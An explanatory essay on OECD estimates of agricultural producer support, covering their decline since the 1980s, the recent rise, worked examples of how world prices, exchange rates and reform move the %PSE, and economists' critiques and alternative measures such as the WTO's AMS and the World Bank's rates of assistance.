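The fall looks sharpest for individual products. In the 1980s, support made up 70-80% of receipts for rice, milk and sugar. By 2022-24, it had fallen to about 15-20% for both rice and sugar, though they are still among the most supported products. The OECD has consistently recorded negative support for milk since 2018.

Part of this change arises because the earliest figures cover only OECD countries, while later ones include large producing countries that hold food prices down. Suppose rich countries produce half of the world's milk by value, with support at 20% of receipts, and the other half comes from countries where support is −30%. The average is −5%, even though dairy farmers in the rich countries still receive 20%. The OECD does find that price support for milk has fallen in the countries that traditionally provided it, but the combined series greatly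 overstates how much their dairy farmers have lost.

Average support can also be near zero when governments intervene a lot. Net support for wheat was close to zero in 2022-24 because some governments raised the price and others lowered it, but positive and negative support together came to 13% of wheat receipts in absolute terms.

Cotton is an exception to the general decline. Support for it rose until the 2000s and has stayed at about 25% of receipts since. American cotton growers did particularly well in 2002-05, when they received 22% of government payments although cotton was only 2% of the value of US farm production. A small group of producers can evidently do much better than farmers as a whole, and national or OECD averages don't show this.

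### The increase since 2023

According to the OECD, total support passed $950 billion in 2025, which was $121 billion, or nearly 15%, more than in 2023. It rose from 17.6% to 19.1% of the value of production, about the same level as in 2008. These figures imply that the value of production grew by between 5% and 6%. If support had grown at the same rate, the 2025 total would have been about $875 billion, or some $75 billion lower.

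These figures measure total support in 56 countries, so the 19.1% is not a %PSE. Arce (2026), in *La OCDE alerta del lado oscuro de las subvenciones al campo*, gives the 2025 total in euros, as more than €845 billion, which is easily mistaken for the $842 billion a year that the previous edition gave for 2022-24. Arce also reports that nearly half of the money goes to measures such as tariffs, import quotas and subsidies for fertiliser or fuel. The share was similar in the previous edition, where the most distorting kinds of support made up $410 billion of the $842 billion.

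In emerging economies, which now provide 58% of support, the increase came mainly from policies that raise prices. In OECD countries it came mainly from budgetary payments to farmers, including a large amount of one-off disaster aid. In 2025 Spain used €34 million from the EU's agricultural reserve and €120 million from its national budget to help farmers with drought, flood damage and higher costs linked to the war in Ukraine. It also aided those affected by the summer's wildfires.

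The American sums are much larger. The US Department of Agriculture forecast direct payments to farmers of $44.3 billion for 2026, $13.8 billion more than in 2025, according to *USDA Forecasts Near Constant Farm Cash Income* (2026) on the economics blog Econbrowser. The department expected disaster aid to stay high, but most of the increase was to come from programmes that pay more when crop prices are low. Farm Policy News' *Farm income to fall in 2026 despite hefty govt payments* (2026) adds that net farm income without government payments would fall by nearly 12%, to $109.1 billion. On these forecasts, payments would provide about 29% of American farmers' net income. The %PSE for the United States is only 8%, largely because it measures support against gross receipts, which are much larger than net income.

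It is unclear whether producer support has started to rise across the OECD. Between 2022-24 and 2023-25, the published average rose from 16.4% to 17.4% for the EU, from 7% to 8% for the United States, and from 32% to more than 35% for Japan. Both periods include 2023 and 2024, so a one-point rise in the average would mean that support was about three points higher in 2025 than in 2022. Yet the OECD average fell from 13.2% in one edition to slightly under 13% in the next. Support could hardly have risen in all three of these large farm economies while the OECD average fell, unless it dropped sharply elsewhere. Revisions between the two editions are a likelier explanation, and they may also account for some of these increases.

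An earlier rise in support also proved temporary. Third World Network reported that OECD support rose from 20% of receipts in 2008 to 22% in 2009, the first increase after six years of decline. In 2010 it fell to 18%, then the lowest figure on record. The present rise has lasted longer, and the American forecast points to at least one more year of it. But total support in 2025 was a smaller share of production than the 20% it averaged in 2010-19, and disaster aid can end as quickly as it began. Two years of growth are too few to show whether the long decline has reversed or only paused again.

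## Why the percentage fell

A government can lower the %PSE by cutting support to farmers. The percentage also falls when world prices rise, when the national currency loses value, or when the value of farm output grows faster than support. The last three can happen without any change in policy, and they may not leave farmers worse off.

### Reform, world prices, exchange rates and growth

In the earlier one-crop example, the domestic price was $250 a tonne, the reference price was $200, and farmers received $300 million in payments, so support made up 28.6% of their gross receipts. Suppose a drought abroad raises the reference price to $240 and nothing else changes. The price gap narrows from $50 to $10 a tonne, which cuts market price support from $500 million to $100 million and the PSE from $800 million to $400 million. Gross farm receipts are still $2,800 million, so the %PSE halves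 to 14.3% without any reform.

Other changes to the same example give different results:

| Change | Market price support | PSE | Gross farm receipts | %PSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $800 million | $2,800 million | 28.6% |
| Reference price rises to $240 | $100 million | $400 million | $2,800 million | 14.3% |
| Government cuts the domestic price to $210 | $100 million | $400 million | $2,400 million | 16.7% |
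| Same price cut, with $400 million in new payments | $100 million | $800 million | $2,800 million | 28.6% |
| Output grows by half | $750 million | $1,050 million | $4,050 million | 25.9% |

Cutting the domestic price lowers the percentage about as much as the drought abroad does, but it costs farmers $400 million a year. If the government makes up the loss with payments, the %PSE returns to its original level, so switching from price support to payments of equal value cannot lower it. A larger harvest lowers the percentage only slightly, because price support grows with every extra tonne and only the fixed payment shrinks relative to receipts.

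A weaker currency lowers the %PSE in the same way as a higher world price. Suppose the country has its own currency, initially worth one dollar, and the dollar then rises 20% against it. Wheat that sells abroad for $200 now costs 240 in local currency, and the %PSE again falls to 14.3%.

The size of the effect depends on the type of policy. The country above holds its domestic price at $250 whatever the reference price. With a 25% tariff instead, the domestic price would start at the same $250 but rise to $300 when the reference price reached $240, and the %PSE would fall only to 27.3%. The OECD argues in its manual that the measure should reflect this difference, because a fixed domestic price transfers more money to farmers when world prices are low. That is correct as accounting, but a government that keeps its price guarantee while world prices rise has taken nothing away from farmers,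 even though the guarantee now costs less to maintain.

### How the OECD splits up a yearly change

To find out what moved the PSE from one year to the next, the OECD first separates price support from payments:

% change in PSE = 100 × (change in market price support + change in payments) ÷ last year's PSE

It then splits the change in price support for each product into an effect of quantity and an effect of the price gap, using the average of the two years for whichever it holds constant:

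Change in price support = (change in quantity × average gap) + (change in gap × average quantity)

A change in either the domestic price or the reference price can change the gap. The reference price is a dollar price multiplied by an exchange rate, and the OECD splits changes in the reference price into dollar-price and exchange-rate effects.

If the harvest in the one-crop country grows from 10 to 11 million tonnes in the year that the reference price rises to $240, price support falls from $500 million to $110 million. The larger harvest adds $30 million (1 million tonnes times an average price gap of $30), and the narrower gap removes $420 million ($40 times an average of 10.5 million tonnes). Relative to last year's PSE of $800 million, the narrower gap lowers the PSE by 52.5% and the larger harvest raises it by 3.75%, for a net fall of just under 49%.

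For the OECD as a whole, the calculation uses changes measured in national currencies and weights each country by its share of the previous year's PSE. The method shows which number changed, but not always why. A drop in the domestic price counts the same whether the government lowered a tariff or a good harvest increased supply in a protected market.

### The price rises of 2007-08, 2010-11 and 2021-22

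World farm prices climbed steeply in 2007, and OECD (2008) traced that year's fall in support largely to them. The OECD overview of 2009 splits the following year's change by country:

| 2007 to 2008, in national currency | Change in PSE | Due to price support | Due to payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −31.5% | −34.3% | +2.7% |
| European Union | +4.3% | +2.1% | +2.1% |
| Japan | +2.7% | +1.9% | +0.8% |
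| OECD countries | −2.1% | −3.5% | +1.5% |

Higher world prices cut American support by almost a third in a year when Congress passed a farm act that kept price support for milk and sugar and raised the target prices for most crops. Across the OECD, support tied to milk dropped from over 40% of milk receipts in 2003-05 to 13% in 2006-08 as dairy prices rose. In the EU and Japan, stronger currencies largely cancelled the effect of higher world prices, so support rose in euros and yen. Receipts rose too, so the %PSE did not rise in either.

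The EU's actions in these years show that some governments had given up few of their support policies. The EU suspended import duties on most cereals at the end of 2007 and restored them the next autumn, once prices had dropped. In January 2009 it resumed export subsidies for some dairy products. Türkiye increased support without waiting for prices to fall. Its marketing boards raised their purchase prices substantially in 2008, and its PSE grew by 38%. The OECD concluded that much of the reduction in support in several countries had come without any explicit government decision, and that support would return if prices fell back. Support did rise in 2009, by about two percentage points.

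Support fell to a record low in 2010 as prices rose again. *Economic Support of Agriculture by World's Countries Falls to Record Low* (2011), an OECD news release reprinted by Agri Marketing, links the low to the price rise. Some governments also spent less on payments, but the OECD, quoted by Third World Network, said this was typically due to built-in mechanisms. Some programmes pay farmers only when prices are low, and disaster payments shrink in years with fewer disasters.

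European farm prices had moved very close to world prices by 2011. In CAP Reform's *OECD reports EU farm transfers at lowest level ever* (2012), Alan Matthews notes that EU farmers received 33% more than world prices in 1995-97 and 5% more in 2009-11. Between 2009 and 2011, the gap fell from 40% to 6% for beef and from 29% to zero for sheepmeat. Yet the EU's average tariff on farm products was still above 15% in 2011.

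Matthews argues that many of these tariffs had stopped affecting prices. If a 30% tariff is enough to keep a product out, a 50% tariff protects farmers no better. A tariff also does not raise the price of a product that a country exports, and the EU exports dairy products. Such a tariff costs consumers nothing for now, but it could still protect farmers if world prices drop. Beef is harder to explain, because the EU was a net importer and its beef tariff was probably worth more than 20%. Matthews suggests that higher processing margins in Europe might hide part of the price gap when the OECD compares prices at the farm. If so, the estimates understate European protection.

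The totals for 2021-22 allow a rougher calculation. Between 2018-20 and 2020-22, OECD support fell by three points as a share of receipts but hardly changed in dollars, so receipts must have grown by about 17%. If support had stayed the same in dollars, that growth alone would have lowered the percentage from 18.2% to 15.6%, or about 2.6 of the three points. Seed World's *OECD Urges Countries to Shift Agricultural Subsidies Toward Innovation* (2024) reports a similar contrast in the OECD's wider group of 54 countries, where total support had fallen since 2021 but remained near its historic high.

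### Evidence of reform

But governments did change their policies. *Agricultural Subsidies* (Legg, 2003) describes how the Uruguay Round of trade talks, concluded in 1994, brought farming under multilateral trade rules for the first time. The signatories agreed to reduce export subsidies, open their markets further and cut the domestic support that distorted trade most. Legg, an OECD official, thought governments had still reformed less than their rhetoric suggested.

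Swiss farm prices went from nearly five times world prices in 1986-88 to 1.83 times world prices in 2006-08. In 2007 Japan abolished its administered prices for wheat, barley, sugar beet, sugar cane and starch potatoes and introduced new direct payments, but it kept high tariffs. The EU moved most of its support into the Single Payment Scheme, which pays farmers according to past entitlements and does not require them to grow anything. Across the OECD, payments of this kind rose from $2 billion a year in 1986-88 to $57 billion in 2006-08.

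The OECD's figures for these two periods show how the balance between price support and payments changed. The last column below is an estimate. In its 2025 overview, the OECD puts transfers from consumers to producers in member countries at $77 billion a year, and the most distorting support, which includes all price support, at $95 billion, or 5.7% of receipts. Price support probably lies between those two amounts.

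| OECD countries | 1986-88 | 2006-08 | 2022-24 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price support | $185 billion | $127 billion | $77-95 billion |
| Payments | $55 billion | $134 billion | $125-143 billion |
| Price support, share of receipts | 28.5% | 11.3% | about 5% |
| Payments, share of receipts | 8.5% | 11.9% | about 8% |
| %PSE | 37% | 23% | 13% |

Payments make up about the same share of receipts as they did in the 1980s, so almost all of the decline in the %PSE comes from lower price support. Explaining the decline therefore requires explaining why domestic and world prices converged.

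Consumers gained most from this. The net cost to buyers fell from 18.1% of their spending in the early 2000s to 1.9% in 2022-24, partly because the OECD subtracts food assistance. Without that deduction, price policies cost buyers about 35% of their spending in 1986-88 and 15% in 2006-08. In 2022-24 they cost $99 billion a year, including import duties. OECD farm output was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the burden was probably 6% or 7% of spending, several times the published net figure but far below the level of the 1980s.

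The lower burden on consumers and its persistence are both consistent with reform. But consumers would also stop paying a premium if world prices rose to meet domestic ones, and their food would be no cheaper. The OECD made this point in 2009, when the implicit tax on consumers was falling while food prices were rising in many countries.

### Support in money and after inflation

The money value of support shows much less of a decline than the percentage does. The PSE of OECD countries rose 9% in dollars, from $240 billion a year in 1986-88 to $261 billion in 2006-08, but fell 12% in euros, from €218 billion to €192 billion. The difference comes entirely from exchange rates, which is one reason to prefer the percentage.

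Inflation matters more, since price rises of just half a percent a year are enough to cancel a 9% increase over twenty years. The OECD has made a proper adjustment for an earlier period. It deflated each country's support by that country's price index and combined the results at purchasing power parities, which correct for differences in price levels between countries. On this basis, the PSE fell by 27% between 1986-88 and 2000-02, about the same proportional fall as in the %PSE.

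The more recent increase is even smaller. Total support in OECD countries was 5% higher in 2020-24 than in the decade before the pandemic, without adjusting for inflation, and inflation of 0.7% a year would cancel that increase. The total also includes food assistance, which grew by 45%. The OECD's figures imply that annual food assistance rose by about $20 billion, which is more than the increase in total support of roughly $17 billion (5% of about $340 billion). Support for farmers themselves therefore probably did not grow in dollars, though a strong dollar may hide some growth in countries such as Japan.

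The OECD attributes the falling share of support in farm receipts to the growth of the farm sector. The figures for payments fit this explanation well. Governments paid farmers about the same number of dollars in 2022-24 as in 2006-08, while receipts grew by nearly half, so payments fell from 12% of receipts to about 8%. Governments did not have to announce any cuts. OECD's *Agriculture and primary sectors* finds that support has also generally declined relative to national economies, with budgetary support averaging 0.4% of GDP in 2024.

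Growth explains less of the fall in price support. As the worked example shows, price support grows with the number of tonnes. Yet its dollar value has dropped by at least a quarter since 2006-08, so the gap between domestic and world prices must have narrowed.

### Whether farmers lost by the change from prices to payments

Between 1986-88 and 2006-08, annual price support in OECD countries fell by $57 billion and payments rose by $79 billion, so in dollars governments more than replaced the support they withdrew. In euros, price support fell by €74 billion and payments rose by €48 billion, so governments replaced only part of it. Neither calculation allows for inflation or for the part of the lost price support that farmers recovered from the market as world prices rose.

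A dollar of payments can also be worth more to a farmer than a dollar of price support, because part of the price support goes toward the cost of producing more. Agritrade cites an OECD review which found that European reforms had made farm policy better at transferring income to farmers. Suppose farmers keep 50 cents of each dollar of price support and 75 cents of each dollar of payments. If a government replaces $500 million of price support with $400 million of payments, the PSE falls by a fifth, but farmers' income from support rises from $250 million to $300 million. Legg points out, however, that farmers may pass on part of a transfer through higher land prices, so a tenant may lose some of it to a landlord.

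Payments have disadvantages for farmers too. Price support rises automatically with output, but a fixed payment loses value every year unless the government raises it. Payments also come with more conditions. The share of OECD producer support that came with restrictions on how farmers used land, animals or other inputs rose from 4% in 1986-88 to 32% in 2006-08. Governments can also trim payments more easily. The EU decided to move up to 10% of its main payments into rural development by 2012, with a further cut for recipients of more than €300,000.

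Support therefore seems to have changed form at first and then slowly lost value. For about twenty years, payments grew quickly as price support fell. Since then they have hardly grown in dollars, and inflation has reduced what they buy. The comparison is approximate because the OECD has gained eight members since 2008, but the new members should have raised total payments, so they cannot explain why growth stalled.

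### How much of the decline came from policy

The %PSE has fallen by about 24 percentage points since 1986-88. Eight of those points came between 2006 and 2010, when the OECD repeatedly cited high world prices, and three more came around 2021-22, when receipts grew much faster than support. If markets account for all eleven points, a little over half of the decline is left to attribute to policy.

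This estimate could be too high or too low. The EU was reforming its sugar, wine and dairy policies between 2006 and 2010, so policy accounts for some of those eight points. But world prices were low in the mid-1980s, and a recovery from that level would have reduced measured support without any reform. When prices slumped again in the late 1990s, support rose almost to its 1986 level.

OECD's *Long Term Trends in Agricultural Policy Impacts* warned that much of the recent progress reflected market conditions and could reverse if commodity prices stopped rising. Prices had fallen well below their 2011 peak by the mid-2010s, but support was about the same share of receipts in 2017-19 as in 2010-12. That share should have risen if high prices alone had caused the earlier decline. These later years provide a better test than the earlier ones, but an incomplete one, because prices were still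 higher than at the start of the century.

The balance of causes probably differs among the three largest OECD farm economies. American support was still high in 2000-02 partly because low prices were triggering payments, so much of its later fall was automatic. For the EU, WATTAgNet's *Europe has unique opportunity to reform farm support* attributes the fall to both high prices and 25 years of reform, and the growth of payments makes the reform hard to dispute. The OECD found only limited progress in Japan up to 2008. Support there fell from 49% of receipts in 2008-10 to about a third in 2022-24, but the yen was also much weaker in the later period, which raises reference prices in yen and narrows their measured gap with domestic prices.

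For OECD countries as a whole, policy may account for between a third and two thirds of the decline. Narrowing that range would require estimating what governments would have done if world prices had stayed low, which no decomposition of past changes can do.

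## What the estimate misses, and other measures of support

The share of the decline that came from policy matters only if the OECD measured support correctly. Economists have disputed its figures since the 1980s, and most of their objections concern market price support.

### World prices that depend on support

The OECD compares domestic prices with world prices in the same year, but world prices would rise if governments stopped supporting farmers, because protected countries would grow less and import more. Suppose wheat sells for $250 a tonne in a protected market and $200 abroad, but would sell for $220 everywhere if all governments ended support. The OECD would measure support of $50 a tonne, although farmers in the protected market would lose only $30.

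The choice of reference price has been most contentious for milk. *The Paradox of Agricultural Subsidies* (Wise 2004) describes a study by the Canadian economist Maurice Doyon and colleagues. The OECD took its milk price from New Zealand, which had removed its most distorting subsidies, but New Zealand's dairy board pegged its export prices to those of heavily subsidised European exporters. Doyon's group recalculated support using the American price, which was about 80% higher in 1989-94. The recalculation cut the estimate of average EU support in 1992-99 from €166 to €17 a tonne. On the new figures, a European cow received about 22 euro cents a day, rather than the more than $2 that campaigners had often claimed.

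The OECD replied that nothing justified using the American price, and called the resulting negative estimates "absurd". Doyon's group answered that it had used the price mainly for comparison, since milk has no reliable world price. The American price probably overcorrects. In a simulation that the group drew on, New Zealand's price rose by more than 50% under free trade. Even a 60% rise would take it only from $161 to about $258 a tonne, well below the American price of $289.

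The OECD's *Agricultural Support* (2004) replies more generally that the estimate is meant to compare what governments do for their farmers, and that the effort needed to hold wheat at $250 depends on the actual price of foreign wheat. Gohin and Levert (2006) summarise two further arguments from Stefan Tangermann, then the OECD's director for agriculture, in *Comparer les politiques agricoles américaines et européennes*. He argued that using free-trade prices instead would first require economists to agree on a model for calculating them. Some estimates would also turn negative, which might wrongly persuade governments that their farmers needed help. Gohin and Levert reject the second argument because nobody can tell from a support estimate alone whether a policy is worthwhile.

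The OECD's benchmark is the better one for judging farmers' influence. A government cannot decide what other governments do, so its farmers receive the whole difference between the domestic price and the import price because of its own policies, whatever has made the imports cheap.

### Exchange rates

A change in the exchange rate can create or remove a price gap even when farm policy stays the same. Legg responds by comparing farming with an unprotected industry. If a country's currency rises and imports become cheaper, manufacturers have to cut their prices, and their support remains zero. Farmers do not have to cut theirs, because the government holds farm prices steady at the border, so their support rises. Legg attributes this rise to the policy of shielding farmers rather than to the exchange rate, which is fair as accounting, although the farmers in this example did not ask for the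 added protection.

The OECD also uses exchange rates to convert support into dollars. When Doyon's group used purchasing power parities instead, the results changed much less than when the group replaced the milk price. Calculating a country's %PSE does not require this conversion.

### Price gaps that policy did not cause

The OECD estimated support for Mexican maize at 47% of receipts in 1999-2001, and about two fifths of this was price support. Yet Wise points out that Mexico had by then dismantled most of its price policies. From 1996 it did not charge the tariff on American maize imported above the agreed quota, and its state trading agency closed in 1999.

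Wise attributes the remaining gap partly to market imperfections and partly to the reference price, which was the American export price. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a US research group, had estimated that American maize sold abroad for 18-33% less than it cost to produce and deliver. When Wise raised the reference price to match these costs, average Mexican price support in 1998-2001 fell from 4.5 billion pesos a year to −720 million. Total support for maize fell from 34% to 18% of receipts.

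The recalculation measures something different from the OECD's estimate. Mexican mills could buy American maize at the low price, so Mexican farmers had to match it. But Wise is right that a price gap can outlast the policies that created it. The OECD calculates a gap only where some policy could cause one, but even an unenforced quota may qualify. Legg concedes that poorly working markets can affect the gap, as they do in India. This is a bigger problem in poorer countries than in the OECD's richest members.

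Market power causes a related problem. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, the OECD assumes that the price gap goes to farmers, but a dairy or grain trader with few competitors may keep part of it. Wise cites British milk, whose farm price fell by about 40% after deregulation while shoppers saw few reductions. In such a case measured support falls and farmers do lose the money, but it does not follow that consumers gained it.

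### Why a transfer is not income

Support raises farm income by less than its full amount, because farmers spend part of it on producing more. The OECD estimates that they keep no more than 25 cents of each extra dollar of price support, about half of a payment based on past entitlements, and all of an unconditional lump sum.

The rest of the money goes to input suppliers and to the owners of land and production quotas, or is lost in inefficient production. Legg notes that in Britain, farm income had long been falling while the wealth held in farmland grew. Farmers who own their land therefore gain more than 25 cents of each dollar, which may help explain why they defend policies that seem to do little for farm incomes. Support tied to output also goes mostly to the largest farms, since roughly 20% of farmers produce 80% of the output.

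The Dutch economists Arie Oskam and Gerrit Meester questioned in 2006 how useful the PSE was as a measure of farm support. They took a PSE of 31% to suggest that farmers' gross revenue would be 31% lower without support. Gohin and Levert treat this as a misreading, because only a model of how production and prices respond could show what farmers would lose. Oskam and Meester also objected that the OECD does not explicitly allow for production quotas, which limit output and so raise world prices. The OECD, often through Tangermann, has answered such critics that the PSE measures governments' effort, not the effects of their policies. The OECD's *Is the Concept of the Producer Support Estimate in Need of Revision?* blames much of the confusion on readers who look only at a few aggregate numbers.

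Gohin and Levert found that more support does not always mean a larger effect on world markets. European support for field crops, measured in euros, exceeded American support, measured in dollars, in every year from 1986 to 2004, and averaged about one and a half times as much. But when they simulated both sets of policies in two models of world trade, the American policies generally had the larger effect. *Optimal agricultural policy and PSE measurement* makes a similar point about reform. If farmland provides benefits beyond food, replacing output subsidies with well-designed payments for those benefits can raise or lower the %PSE.

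### Favours that the OECD does not count

A special exemption for farmers departs from the general policies that the OECD uses as its baseline. But the PSE counts only transfers from taxpayers and consumers, so it leaves out exemptions whose burden falls on others, as it often does. The table shows how these rules apply to some common kinds of special treatment.

| Favour | Who bears the cost | Does it belong in the PSE? |
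|---|---|---|
| Irrigation water at a lower charge than others pay | Taxpayers | Yes, as lost revenue |
| Inheritance tax relief for farms only | Taxpayers | Yes, as a tax concession |
| Inheritance tax relief for all family firms | Taxpayers | No, because it is not specific to farming |
| Exemption from a pollution tax | Taxpayers | Yes, as a tax concession |
| Exemption from a pollution rule | People whom the pollution harms | No |
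| Exemption from overtime pay | Farm workers | No |
| Biofuel mandate | Buyers of fuel and food | No, if it raises domestic and world prices equally |

The PSE leaves out some exemptions that benefit farmers but cost the government nothing. In the United States, for example, federal law does not require overtime pay for farm workers or discharge permits for water that drains off irrigated fields. Support that does belong in the PSE can also be hard to value. The OECD measures cheap water by comparing what farmers pay with what other domestic users pay, so if a government undercharges everyone equally, the PSE records no support.

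Vilela and Pinto (2012), in *Greening Agricultural Support Indicators*, tried to adjust the PSE for the environmental costs of farming. Legg had argued against such adjustments because the PSE measures money transfers and because environmental damage is very hard to value.

Biofuel mandates can even lower measured support. A mandate requires fuel companies to blend in a minimum amount of fuel made from crops. Suppose it raises the world price of maize from $200 to $220 a tonne. In a country that grows 10 million tonnes and has no tariff, farmers receive an extra $200 million, but the price gap is still zero. If the country instead held its price at $250, farmers would gain nothing and the PSE would fall by $200 million.

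Gohin and Levert make a similar complaint about American food aid and export credits. The OECD has recorded no price support for the main American field crops since 1996, although both programmes continued. Food aid takes grain off the commercial market, which may raise prices for farmers everywhere. American growers could gain more than others, because higher world prices also slow any cut in the minimum prices their government guarantees the following year. Gohin and Levert suggest counting the money spent on food aid as price support, but admit that their argument is largely theoretical.

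Some governments have required farmers to leave land idle in return for payments. The OECD counts the payment as support but does not deduct the value of the lost crop. Suppose a farmer earns $300 a hectare on 100 hectares. The government requires 10 hectares to be left idle and pays $20 a hectare on all 100. The PSE rises by $2,000, but the farmer loses $3,000 on the idle land and ends up $1,000 worse off. The United States dropped its requirement to idle land in 1996, and the OECD did not count the freedom to plant those fields again as support.

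These omissions matter because farmers could turn their influence to forms of support that the OECD does not record. A lobby that can no longer win a higher tariff may still win a biofuel mandate or a delay to a pesticide rule.

### The WTO's measure and other alternatives

Governments also report farm support to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which uses the Aggregate Measurement of Support (AMS) to enforce the limits agreed in the Uruguay Round. The AMS covers only the domestic policies that negotiators considered most distorting, known as the amber box. It leaves out tariffs and export subsidies, which have their own limits. It also leaves out payments under schemes that restrict production (the blue box), payments that distort trade little or not at all (the green box), and some support below a minimum threshold.

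The AMS measures price support as the difference between the administered price, which the government sets, and the average world price in 1986-88. It uses neither the market price nor the current world price, so a government can cut its AMS without changing what farmers receive.

The country in the earlier example grows 10 million tonnes of wheat. The government guarantees a price of $250 a tonne, a tariff keeps the market price at that level, and farmers also receive $30 a tonne from the budget. The current reference price is $200, and the world price in 1986-88 was $150. The AMS uses the 1986-88 price, so it is $100 × 10 million plus $300 million in payments, or $1.3 billion. The PSE uses the current price, so it is $50 × 10 million plus the same payments, or $800 million.

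| Policy | AMS | PSE |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed price, tariff and payment per tonne | $1,300 million | $800 million |
| Government ends the guarantee but keeps the tariff | $300 million | $800 million |
| It also bases the payments on past area, with no duty to produce | $0 | $800 million |

The %PSE stays at 28.6% throughout. Payments based on past area give farmers less reason to overproduce, but farmers receive as much support at the end as at the start. Japan's 2007 reform of its administered prices, which left high tariffs in place, was similar.

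The AMS has one advantage for studying political decisions. A rise in the world price to $240 would again halve the PSE but leave the AMS unchanged. However, inflation distorts the AMS over time, because the reference price stays fixed in 1980s money while administered prices usually rise.

Another measure, the nominal rate of assistance, expresses support relative to what farmers would earn without it. The World Bank uses this rate in its long historical dataset. Effective rates of assistance also subtract the cost of tariffs on farm inputs such as tractors, which the OECD does not deduct. Anderson, Martin and Valenzuela also include support for food processors in *The relative importance of global agricultural subsidies and market access*, and find that import barriers provide 75% of the world total.

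Wise prefers to measure support per hectare, which was $122 in the United States and $53 in Mexico in 1999-2001, although support as a share of gross farm receipts was similar, at 23% and 18%. Part of the per-hectare gap reflects higher American yields. If two governments each add $50 to the price of a tonne of maize, the country with three times the yield provides three times as much support per hectare.

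### Errors that could change the trend

An error that inflates the estimate by the same proportion every year overstates the level of support but not its proportional decline. The error from ignoring support's effect on world prices is probably close to this. In the earlier example, wheat sold for $250 in the protected market, $200 abroad and $220 under free trade. If halving support lowers the domestic price to $235 and raises the world price to $210, the measured gap halves from $50 to $25, and farmers' gain compared with free trade also halves, from $30 to $15.

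Quality differences and market power should also affect mainly the level of the estimate, not its trend. If processors had gained bargaining power since the 1980s, however, some of the measured fall in price support would be money farmers lost to processors. The American exemptions for farm labour and irrigation runoff predate 1986, so they add to the true level of support but don't explain any of the decline. Exchange rates mostly distort comparisons between individual years, although a long period of weakness, like the yen's, can also affect the trend.

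Biofuel mandates could distort the trend more seriously. The American mandate dates from 2005 and expanded while high world prices were lowering measured support. Some of the decline that seems to come from market forces may therefore reflect a policy that helped farmers.

The change from price support to payments makes the PSE a poor guide to the trend in what farmers gain. If farmers keep a quarter of price support and half of today's payments, support added income worth about 5% of their receipts in 2022-24. In 1986-88 it added 9-11%, depending on whether farmers kept a quarter or half of the payments made then. On these rough assumptions, the income from support has fallen by about half, while support itself has fallen by two thirds.

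Unrecorded support is unlikely to have offset the whole decline since the 1980s. To keep total support at 37% of receipts, new unrecorded support would have to be worth about $400 billion a year in OECD countries, nearly twice the support that the OECD records there. If biofuel mandates raised all farm prices by 5%, they would provide about $75 billion of this, though livestock farmers would lose some of it to higher feed prices. That $75 billion is about 4.5% of receipts, almost as much as the fall in recorded support since 2010-12, so unrecorded support could have offset much of the recent decline.

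## Farm support against farming's shrinking weight since the 1950s

In the thirty years before 1986, support to farmers in rich countries rose while farming's economic weight fell. Both have fallen since. The OECD's series starts in 1986, when support was close to its highest level since at least 1955, so support and farming's weight appear to move together over the period it covers.

### Assistance to farmers since 1955

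The evidence for those years comes from a World Bank project led by the economist Kym Anderson. *Five Decades of Distortions to Agricultural Incentives* (Anderson 2009) presents estimates for 75 countries, going back to 1955 where the data allow. The project measures support by the nominal rate of assistance, the percentage by which policy raises farmers' gross returns above what they would be without it.

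In the one-crop example the rate is 40%, because it divides the PSE by the value of the crop at the reference price, while the %PSE is 28.6%. This formula converts the rate into a %PSE:

%PSE = 100 × rate of assistance ÷ (100 + rate of assistance)

The conversion is only rough. The project estimated price gaps for about 70% of farm output and relied on its country specialists' guesses for the rest. Its main figures also leave out "decoupled" payments, which do not depend on how much of a product the farmer currently grows and which Anderson reports separately. The first two columns of figures below include these payments, but the regional columns do not.

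| Period | Rich countries, rate of assistance | Rich countries, approximate %PSE | Western Europe, rate | US and Canada, rate | Japan, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955-59 | 22% | 18% | 44% | 13% | 39% |
| 1960-64 | 29% | 22% | 57% | 11% | 46% |
| 1965-69 | 32% | 24% | 68% | 11% | 50% |
| 1970-74 | 24% | 19% | 46% | 7% | 47% |
| 1975-79 | 31% | 24% | 56% | 7% | 67% |
| 1980-84 | 41% | 29% | 74% | 13% | 72% |
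| 1985-89 | 55% | 36% | 82% | 19% | 119% |
| 1990-94 | 46% | 31% | 64% | 16% | 116% |
| 1995-99 | 39% | 28% | 44% | 11% | 120% |
| 2000-04 | 39% | 28% | 37% | 17% | 120% |
| 2005-07 | 26% | 21% | 18% | 11% | 81% |

The rich-country averages include Turkey and, from the 1990s, Europe's formerly socialist economies. The averages are close to the OECD's figures of 37% for 1986-88 and 28% for 2000-02, partly because Anderson takes the decoupled payments from OECD data.

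Support doubled as a share of receipts between the late 1950s and the late 1980s. Most of the increase was in Western Europe and Japan. American and Canadian assistance fell until the 1970s and did not clearly exceed its 1950s level until the second half of the 1980s. Australia and New Zealand, which export much of what they grow, never went above 11%.

The only interruption came in the early 1970s, when world food prices soared. *Annual Estimates of Distortions to Agricultural Incentives in High-Income Countries* (Valenzuela, Croser and colleagues, 2008) shows, for example, that assistance to the Austrian products it covers fell from 43% in 1971 to −13% in 1974, then returned to 42% by 1978. Domestic prices probably stayed fairly steady while world prices rose above them and fell back.

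Low world prices also exaggerate the peak. In 1986 real world food prices were at their lowest since 1930, which Anderson blames on an export subsidy war between Western Europe and North America. But assistance had already reached 41% in 1980-84, nearly twice its level in 1955-59, so the price slump cannot explain most of the rise.

Gaps in the data are another reason for caution about the late 1980s. The Austrian series has no figures for milk, beef or pigmeat before 1986, and total measured assistance jumps from 27% in 1985 to 55% in 1986, when those products are added. Similar breaks may affect other countries. But Western Europe's increase from 44% to 74% came earlier and does not depend on the Austrian break.

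Farmers also gained relative to other producers. Anderson measures this with the relative rate of assistance, which compares support for farm goods with support for other goods that countries can trade:

Relative rate = 100 × [(100 + farm rate) ÷ (100 + non-farm rate) − 1]

In rich countries excluding Turkey and the formerly socialist economies, the farm rate for traded goods rose from 23% in 1955-59 to 55.5% in 1985-89. Over the same period, the non-farm rate fell from 7.5% to 3.2% as governments cut tariffs on manufactures in successive trade talks. The relative rate rose from 14% to 51%, but lower industrial tariffs account for only about six points of that increase.

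### Farming's loss of workers and output

Anderson reports both total support and support per farm worker, so dividing the total by the per-worker figure gives the approximate number of workers. The figures below are for Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. They include decoupled payments, and monetary values are in US dollars at 2000 prices.

| Period | Farm workers | Support per year | Support per worker |
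|---|---|---|---|
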